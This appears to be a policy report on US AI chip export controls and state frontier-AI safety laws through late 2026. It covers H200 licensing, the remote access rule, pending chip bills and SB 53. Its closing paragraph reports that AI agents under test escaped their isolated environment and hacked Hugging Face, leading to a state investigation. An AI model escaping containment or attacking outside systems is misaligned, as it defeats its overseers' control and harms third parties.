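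The rule eased the policy only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. This distinction makes more sense as a way to channel sales through a route the government could supervise than as a way to limit who controls the chips, since an American inspector can visit a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so under the rule they had to enter the United States for testing before going to China.

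BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. Officials could still refuse a licence to a company that met every condition, and they could stop sales by withdrawing a laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason".

### How few H200s China bought

The government granted H200 licences in May 2026, five months after the president's announcement. Nvidia said the licences had not generated much interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In the second quarter, H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

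That percentage gives a rough ceiling on deliveries. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $51 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025. If that figure had doubled by mid-2026 and an H200 sold for $30,000, one per cent of the revenue would have come from sales of about 34,000 chips. The real number could be much lower, and either way it is small compared with the estimates of smuggling.

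Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

The Chinese government probably did more than BIS to keep sales low. Chinese companies wanted computing power, as the high prices for smuggled servers show, and by then American policy allowed them to apply for it. But their government wanted them to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and it distrusted chips whose sale Washington supervised. Sales after the American loosening are therefore a poor guide to how many chips China would buy in an open market. The loosening does show that an administration was willing to allow sales, and a future Chinese government could accept such an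 offer.

China can also put pressure on Nvidia directly. Nvidia's top lawyer testified that the company agreed to "non-public" conditions to get Chinese regulators to approve a key deal (PBS News, *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows*, 2026). A multinational chipmaker can have obligations to both the US and Chinese governments, and Congress may not know what its obligations to China are.

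### The legal dispute over paying for licences

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Critics of the revenue shares argue that taking 15 or 25 per cent of an exported chip's price is such a tax. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because it was based on the value of the goods rather than the exporter's use of port services. A revenue share also rises with the value of the goods and is unrelated to what BIS spends reviewing an application.

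A second objection is that the Export Control Reform Act prohibits the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. A payment that a company must promise before BIS will approve its licence looks very much like such a fee, although the government could argue that it is charging for the sales, not the application.

The government's best defence of the 15 per cent arrangement is that the companies agreed to it. Nobody has a right to an export licence, and Nvidia could have avoided the payment by not selling. The H20s could also go from Asian factories to China without entering the United States, so they were arguably never "exported from any State". But the constitutional ban on export taxes would have little effect if the government could avoid it by prohibiting an export and then selling permission.

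The January rule does not mention any payment, so the administration used a tariff to collect the 25 per cent. On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, with exemptions for chips that American data centres and other domestic users needed. The tariff would apply to an H200 bound for China when it arrived in the United States for testing. The Constitution lets the government tax imports, so this was legally safer than a charge on exports. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, because the exemptions mean it falls mainly on chips bound for China.

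It may be hard to get a court to decide these questions. The companies that pay are the obvious plaintiffs, but they wanted the licences and need BIS to approve more. The 2018 act also bars the usual way of challenging BIS's decisions, though it does not bar constitutional claims.

The payments also weaken the security case for the controls. A payment to the US Treasury does not make the H200 any less useful to China's armed forces, and if the chip would not help them, the government should not need to restrict it. A defender could coherently reply that the risk is moderate and the money compensates the country for accepting it, but the administration would then need to explain why 25 per cent is enough. A government that earns money from licensed sales also has a reason to keep approving them, whatever it learns about where the chips go.

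### The Nvidia scandal and the November rule

In November 2026, allegations emerged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset. He resigned and returned to the job later that month. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought the news made new chip laws more likely, partly because Huang was close to President Trump.

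BIS released its remote access rule on 15 November. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal.

The timing supports Dille's description, but BIS had been working on a replacement for the diffusion rule since 2025 and could not have written the whole rule in a week. The scandal more likely determined when the rule came out, and perhaps how strict it was. Morrison Foerster noted that lawyers had generally expected some of the rule's provisions but not others.

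According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House. Agencies rarely announce that somebody else wrote their regulations, so the wording suggests that Commerce did not control the decision, though the release gives no reason for this.

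BIS closed this gap under pressure at home. Only ten days earlier, it had filed the notice extending the suspension of the affiliates rule, which left another gap open to preserve the truce with China.

On 30 November, shortly before Huang testified to Congress, Nvidia expanded its own export control programme, as Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. According to Faisal, this included requiring specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. Such a requirement can bind customers by contract, but nothing in the announcement would stop Nvidia from dropping it once the issue drew less attention.

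### Three bills for the defence act

Supporters of tighter controls tried to put them into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it can become law without its own floor time. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025 as part of that year's defence bill, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

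| Bill | What it would require | Whom it would mainly bind |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; reports to Congress before other licences | Chip sellers and the Commerce Department |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips; reports of diversion or tampering | Chip exporters |
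| MATCH Act | Allied controls on chipmaking tools within 150 days, or American controls on the allies' companies | Foreign toolmakers |

Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act would temporarily remove BIS's power to license exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200. BIS already presumes that it will refuse these licences. For less advanced chips such as the H200, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access. Congress would then have 30 days to block a licence. Faisal reported that the bill would also address Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

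The Chip Security Act, from Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, aims to locate chips after they leave the United States. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a computer whose position is known and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A fast enough reply could show that a server sold to Singapore was not in Beijing, though it would not give the server's exact location.

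The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of Cotton's bill 42–0 in March 2026. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google objected in September that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology would do harm. China's treatment of the H20 partly supports this objection. But customers who do not intend to move their chips have less to fear from tracking, and the bill would now let Commerce accept inventory monitoring as an alternative.

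The MATCH Act would settle a long-running dispute with allies by setting a deadline for countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls like the American ones. Commerce and State would press them to do so, and if they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. BIS currently exempts both countries from its rules on foreign-made tools. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators then softened the part on repairs so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban.

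Beijing criticised all three measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move to put them in the defence bill as a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

By September the bills were in a large package of amendments that both parties had agreed on, but the defence bill itself was stuck until after the November elections. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed, and that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include them.

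The leaders' agreement did not make the measures law. On 7 December Scott said only that the three bills could accompany the next legislation that Congress passed and the president signed, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text dated 8 December, was still a bill awaiting votes. None of the titles of its nine divisions mentions chips or export controls, but one is "Other Matters", so the titles do not show whether the bill includes the measures.

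### Whether a statute would last longer

Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued that Congress should set AI export policy in legislation rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, criticised Washington for "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China could exploit. The record of 2025 and 2026 supports them on one point, which is that the executive branch can easily loosen its own controls. BIS could drop the H20 restriction in practice without publishing anything, and it suspended the affiliates rule with a short notice. If a statute banned Blackwell sales to China, a president who wanted to allow them would have to persuade Congress to change the law or openly break it.

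Defenders of executive control can answer that a president needs something to bargain with. If the administration could not have suspended the affiliates rule, China might have kept its rare-earth controls. Supporters of the bills would say they want a statute because it would limit what the president can offer, and Beijing has less reason to demand a concession that the president cannot deliver.

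Despite the reversals, BIS has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. It has been much less consistent about how readily it grants those licences. A statute that only required a licence would therefore preserve the part of the policy that has already lasted. To keep the whole policy stable, Congress has to restrict approvals, as AI OVERWATCH would for Blackwell chips.

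That restriction would last only 18 months. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, the ban would end around the middle of 2028, and BIS could then approve Blackwell sales again. An expiry date makes some sense for a technical rule, since a chip that looks dangerous in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028. But the ban would last less than half as long as the presumption of denial that BIS applied to H200-class chips and then dropped.

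The 30-day review may be weaker still. Congress can review large arms sales in a similar way, but to stop one it has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. It has never blocked a sale that way, although it has sometimes persuaded an administration to delay or change one. If chip licences work the same way, opponents will need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

A statute also depends on the executive to enforce it. BIS left the diffusion rule unenforced for 18 months while it was still law, and an administration could similarly undercut a tracking requirement by writing weak standards or opening few cases. Congress could respond by holding hearings or withholding funding. Those responses are slow, but Congress could not easily do as much about an informal promise to Nvidia.

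Congress may find it easiest to pass a law that codifies what the administration already does. Banks presented AI OVERWATCH as a way to do this for President Trump's restrictions, which made it easier for Republicans to support. Such a law makes a policy harder to bargain away later but adds little to what companies must do now. The Chip Security and MATCH Acts would add more. The first would require exporters to track their chips, which they have no general duty to do yet, and the second would set a deadline for allied toolmakers that their own governments have not accepted.

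## Whom the controls bind: chip sellers, foreign buyers and AI developers

Suppose BIS refuses a licence for 10,000 AI chips that a Chinese company wants for its data centre in Malaysia. The seller has the legal duty not to ship without a licence. It loses a sale, the Chinese company doesn't get the chips, and the Malaysian builders, power suppliers and banks that expected to work on the data centre lose business. An American company training a rival model in Texas has no legal duty here and loses nothing.

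People who say the chip controls "bind" somebody may mean any of these effects. The table lists the effects separately for the main groups of companies.

| Party | Legal duty | What it cannot freely get or do | Main cost or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers (Nvidia, AMD) | Get licences and check customers | Sell top chips to Chinese companies abroad | Lost sales, unsold stock, redesigned products |
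| Toolmakers (Applied Materials, ASML) | Get licences for tools, parts and repairs | Supply advanced Chinese factories | Lost sales and, for some, large fines |
| Foundries and chip packagers (TSMC, Samsung) | Presume that an advanced processor needs a licence | Accept some designers' orders without proof | Checks on customers, lost orders |
| Cloud companies with data centres abroad | Since November 2026, get a licence before serving large Chinese customers | Rent out large clusters to Chinese companies | Lost rent, harder borrowing |
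| US frontier AI developers | None for training at home, some for building abroad | Place chips in certain countries without a licence | Less competition for chips |
| Chinese developers | Not to buy or move chips in breach of the rules, though US officials can rarely enforce this | Buy top chips, or rent many of them abroad | Higher prices, weaker chips, delays |

The costs to sellers are the easiest to measure. Nvidia first expected the April 2025 restriction on the H20 to cost it $5.5 billion, the figure given in Brookings' *Ball game's over*, but eventually took a charge of about $4.5 billion. For American developers, by contrast, the supply conditions in the January 2026 rule on the H200, published in the Federal Register, are closer to a guarantee of chips than a restriction.

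One company can appear in several rows. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power and trains frontier models, so it has duties as an exporter and a cloud provider that it does not have as a developer.

### Renting chips before and after November 2026

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that a company selling computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, as 황 (2026) recounts in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*. BIS's enforcement arm was reviewing these arrangements by August 2026, but they were still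 "perfectly legal", according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

Under the remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, BIS regulates the chips that make renting compute possible, without declaring the rental itself an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. As in the 2023 rule, a company is considered to be from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Compute that reaches such a company through an intermediary also counts, as 박 (2026) notes in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

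The rule also covers chips that are already installed. In the export regulations, a "transfer" within a foreign country includes a change in who uses an item or what they use it for, even if nobody moves it. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips to serve a Japanese bank and later rents them to Alibaba, that change can require a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain an American chip. Export rules often ignore a small share of American content, but this one does not.

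Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Nvidia sells chips of the B200's generation in racks of 72, so five racks would exceed the threshold. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

The BIS threshold is low compared with what frontier training takes, but it is near the size of cluster that could produce a strong model of two years ago. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. A cluster of 760 H800s could have done that work in about five months.

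BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single whole, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by splitting a customer's chips between sites. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 in Singapore. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the operator's chips need a licence.

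This way of counting restricts training more effectively than it restricts running finished models. Chips at unconnected sites can't easily train one model together, so a developer has a strong reason not to split them up. But each site can run a chatbot for its own users without the others. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay under the threshold at every site, although BIS could argue that sites serving a single product form a whole.

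Data centres that were providing this much compute to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS means to cut them off from new chips. The deadline is tight because BIS's normal procedure can take just as long. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's current statements on the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 advice may hesitate to send BIS a full description of its Chinese business.

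The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications to rent chips remotely to Chinese companies case by case, whereas applications to sell chips to Chinese-headquartered buyers still mostly face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. So BIS would probably refuse to let Alibaba buy 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, but might let a Malaysian company rent the same chips to Alibaba. BIS said that the rule aligned remote access with its controls on shipments, but although both require a licence, the policies for granting one differ. Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the rule "prohibited" large-scale renting by China. That will be true only if BIS refuses most applications, and it has had little time to decide any.

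The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social network. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary. But the same chips could select videos during the day and train a language model at night, so an operator relying on the exemption would need to know what its customer is running.

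### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

The November rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is American. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. A draft reportedly also included Norway and South Africa, according to 황. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

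Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide these applications case by case, looking at the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Much of the pressure is therefore on governments, although the rule's legal duties fall on companies. Malaysia is considering a law to make data centres disclose their operators and their imports of AI chips. Indonesia has promised to implement the American rule, and Singapore is seeking trusted access.

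The exclusion covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the seller reports the transaction. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each ordered 5,000 H200s for use in Johor to train the same kind of medical model, Microsoft's supplier would file a report, while the Malaysian company's supplier would have to apply for a licence. A German or Japanese company's supplier would also have to apply, although both countries are close American allies.

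The exclusion is good evidence that the rule depends more on the customer's nationality than on how the customer uses the compute. Microsoft would not have to show that its model was safe, or even say what it was training. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, described the rule in the same terms in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would protect the American lead.

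BIS could defend the exclusion on enforcement grounds rather than on nationality for its own sake. It worries that someone will pass chips on to China, and it can more easily inspect, fine or prosecute a company headquartered in Seattle than one in Johor. An American headquarters is therefore a reasonable sign of lower risk, though the Super Micro prosecution suggests it is an imperfect one.

The recommender exemption depends on what a tenant does with the chips, and the 12 million threshold depends on how many it has, but BIS applies these tests only to customers from China and the other embargoed countries. A French developer could rent 50,000 H100s in Norway to train any kind of model without triggering the remote access control. American companies still face some limits in the five countries. For example, one would need a licence to rent a large cluster in Johor to ByteDance, because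 the American exclusion does not apply to the remote access control.

### Who pays in South-East Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the regional boom depended on Chinese demand, and Garcia Herrero finds that Chinese firms dominate the compute rental market there. 박 reported that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand at existing and planned data centres.

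Within days, lenders slowed or paused four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion to data-centre operators serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Some lenders wanted new clauses on export controls before they would proceed. A bank that lends against ten years of rent from ByteDance has to consider whether BIS will let ByteDance stay. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by the end of November, so these may turn out to be delays. Still, they show that the rule was affecting companies with no duty under it before BIS had punished anyone.

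The burden in the region falls partly on people with whom the United States has no dispute. A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers now needs a licence to expand and may wait months for it, while a nearby American competitor needs no licence. Over time this could move business from local operators to American cloud companies, though BIS has not said it intends this.

### Four hard cases

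The controls do not restrict a domestic AI developer that buys its chips and trains its models in the United States, but some other companies and people are closer to being covered.

An American developer that wants to train abroad, or its supplier, may need a licence. They would not need one in Britain or Japan, and in the five countries the developer could use the exclusion. But Morrison Foerster note that the November rule restored the older licence requirements for a larger group of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The American exclusion covers only the five countries, so a developer could not freely put a large cluster in Abu Dhabi.

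The government attaches conditions to such projects. When it announced authorisations for some Middle Eastern countries, it said any licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The law firm thinks the administration has in practice kept many of the diffusion rule's demands by negotiating them deal by deal. These conditions bind developers building in the Gulf, but they concern who can reach the chips, so a developer that meets them can train whatever it likes.

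Whether an American cloud company needs a licence to serve a Chinese tenant depends largely on where the chips are. It needs one if the chips are in Malaysia and the tenant is large, but the November rule does not apply to chips in Virginia, because it covers chips going to data centres overseas. TweakTown's *Loophole* relayed a report by The Information that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle for use in the United States. Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly discussed setting up their own American data centres.

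In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* adds that this would include some access to chips in the United States. BIS would then have authority over the Virginia case, and American cloud companies would have to check their customers much more closely. But the bill concerns foreign users, so it would place no new restrictions on an American developer renting the same chips.

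A Chinese-owned company can also buy chips inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its May 2026 guidance that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers applies to "all destinations outside the United States". A sale from Nvidia to a Chinese company's warehouse in California is not an export. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Sellers could supply Aivres without a licence, and it was a main supplier to Megaspeed.

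Other rules narrow this gap but do not close it. Aivres needs a licence to send chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad, and since November it has also needed one to send them to a Singaporean company. The ban on knowingly assisting a violation also covers Aivres's suppliers. But a Chinese company that keeps its chips in Texas and trains a model there needs no export licence for them. BIS can at least find those chips, and officials could inspect or seize them far more easily than chips in Malaysia. The finished model is harder to keep in the country because its weights can be sent to Beijing over the internet, and no entry on the control list has specifically covered them since BIS removed the weights control.

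The last case is a Chinese engineer working at an American AI laboratory. When a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner in the United States, even in conversation, US law has long treated it as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. Chip designers deal with this rule often because technology for designing processors has been controlled for many years.

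The rule restricts AI laboratories much less. A Chinese citizen can run experiments on 20,000 H100s without a licence, because using a chip does not count as receiving the technology to make one. BIS left deemed exports out of the main licence requirements it created for advanced chips in 2022 and 2023. The methods and code for training a language model are mostly not on the control list either. The rule affects laboratories that design their own chips more, but mainly in their chip teams.

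In applying the chip rules, BIS looks at where a company or its parent has its headquarters and largely ignores the citizenship of its engineers. ByteDance may not freely rent a large cluster even if the engineers in its Singapore office are American, whereas OpenAI may rent one even if some of its engineers are Chinese.

Whether the controls reach a developer depends as much on where it operates as on who owns it. They can reach American developers that build abroad, but they do not reach developers that buy chips and train in the United States, even Chinese-owned ones. They do not regulate how anyone trains a model in the United States.

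### Whether a rule that spares domestic developers governs AI

Critics can argue that such a rule is trade or defence policy, and that calling it AI governance confuses the issue. American companies train most of the world's leading models, but the chip controls do not require them to test a model for dangerous abilities, report an accident or delay a release. A company would not break these rules by losing control of a system it had built in Texas. The state safety laws do place some duties on these companies, but they are separate from export control.

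The critics can also argue that, by keeping chips from Chinese competitors and protecting American supply, the controls may help frontier companies build faster. A government worried about the pace or safety of AI development in general would be unlikely to start by exempting the leading companies.

Compute largely determines who can develop advanced AI, so a government that allocates compute is governing AI development, even if it doesn't talk about safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to undermine the ability of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. Refusing a developer 10,000 chips probably changes what it builds more than requiring it to publish a safety policy. Governments often regulate an activity by deciding who may take part in it. Banking law, for example, covers who may own a bank as well as how the bank lends.

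The two sides are mostly answering different questions.

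## Frontier safety rules: what failed, what passed and in what form

From October 2023, American politicians and officials repeatedly tried to impose safety duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. The table groups the main attempts by outcome.

| Measure | Main duty on frontier AI developers | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Report large training runs and test results to the government | Revoked, January 2025 |
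| BIS reporting proposal, September 2024 | Report planned training runs every quarter | Never finished |
| California's SB 1047 | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | Passed in a weaker form, in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Passed in a weaker form, takes effect in January 2027 |
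| Draft White House order, May 2026 | Submit models for up to 90 days of testing | Abandoned for a voluntary scheme |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Design models to prevent catastrophe, accept a government power to block release | Unfinished |

By early December 2026, no American statute or regulation expressly required a developer to hold back a model that was too dangerous, or let an official stop its release. In that sense safety rules stalled, though disclosure requirements for developers did not.

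### The 2023 order and the reporting rule BIS never finished

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company had to describe its plans, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

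In January 2024 the White House said it had begun compelling these reports. For about a year, some developers therefore had a federal duty concerning the safety of their own models. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were or whether they changed anything. A company could also report an alarming test result and release the model anyway, because the order gave nobody the power to object.

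In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reporting permanent. Developers would have had to notify the agency every quarter if they planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully failing to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

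The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. In the more than three months before the change of president, BIS issued its rules on memory, chipmaking tools, foundries and worldwide chip sales, but it did not finish the reporting rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, including the instruction on which the proposal was based. A finished rule might not have survived either, but Trump would have had to repeal it or leave it unenforced, as he did with the diffusion rule.

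### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went much further than reporting. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and add a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable.

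The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. If a breach caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used in training, and 30 per cent for later breaches. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first breach and $60 million for each later one.

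California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

Newsom had a point about compute thresholds. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which works out to roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twenty-fifth of SB 1047's threshold. But exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 focuses even more on the biggest developers than SB 1047 did, so its scope can't explain why he signed it. The more important change was in what it requires of developers.

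### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped the new bill. In the resulting approach, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get some power to check their claims.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. Smaller companies that train a model using more than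 10²⁶ operations have some of these duties, but don't have to publish a framework.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model or require a shutdown mechanism or an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties.

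New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York, however, requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. New York's law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

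There is a reasonable case for requiring only disclosure. AEI calls disclosure the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legislature that wrote safety tests into law in 2024 would probably have designed them for models that answer questions, not for teams of agents that can break into other companies' servers. SB 53 also requires more than paperwork, because a developer can be liable for leaving out a safeguard it promised in its framework.

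SB 53's weakness is that each developer writes the safety framework it must follow. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act on its own for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company can resolve such an ambiguity in its own favour by revising its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. Under the chip export controls, Nvidia could design a chip to fall below the threshold but couldn't change the threshold itself, because BIS set it.

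### The state laws beside the chip controls

As written, the state laws have the legal duty, clear addressee and penalty that a binding rule needs, but they require less than the chip controls and their penalties are much lighter.

| Test | Chip controls | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Get a licence before shipping | Publish and follow a framework, report certain incidents | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
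| Addressee | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered item | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | Civil: about $374,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison. Loss of export privileges | Civil: $1 million | Civil: $1 million, then $3 million |
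| Effect on conduct | Redesigned chips, lost sales, settlements of up to $300 million | Published frameworks, with an unclear effect on what companies release | None yet required by law |

The penalty for a chip violation grows with the size of the sale, whereas SB 53 sets the same maximum per violation for every model and company. California would have to prove 252 separate violations to match what Applied Materials paid for 56 shipments. Neither California nor New York has a sanction comparable to BIS's denial orders.

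The duties also differ in timing. An exporter needs permission before it can lawfully ship. A developer under SB 53 decides for itself that a model is ready and publishes its reasons when it releases the model. The attorney general can go to court later if the reasons are bad.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's first big court case against a frontier developer over the behaviour of its models relies on much older law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

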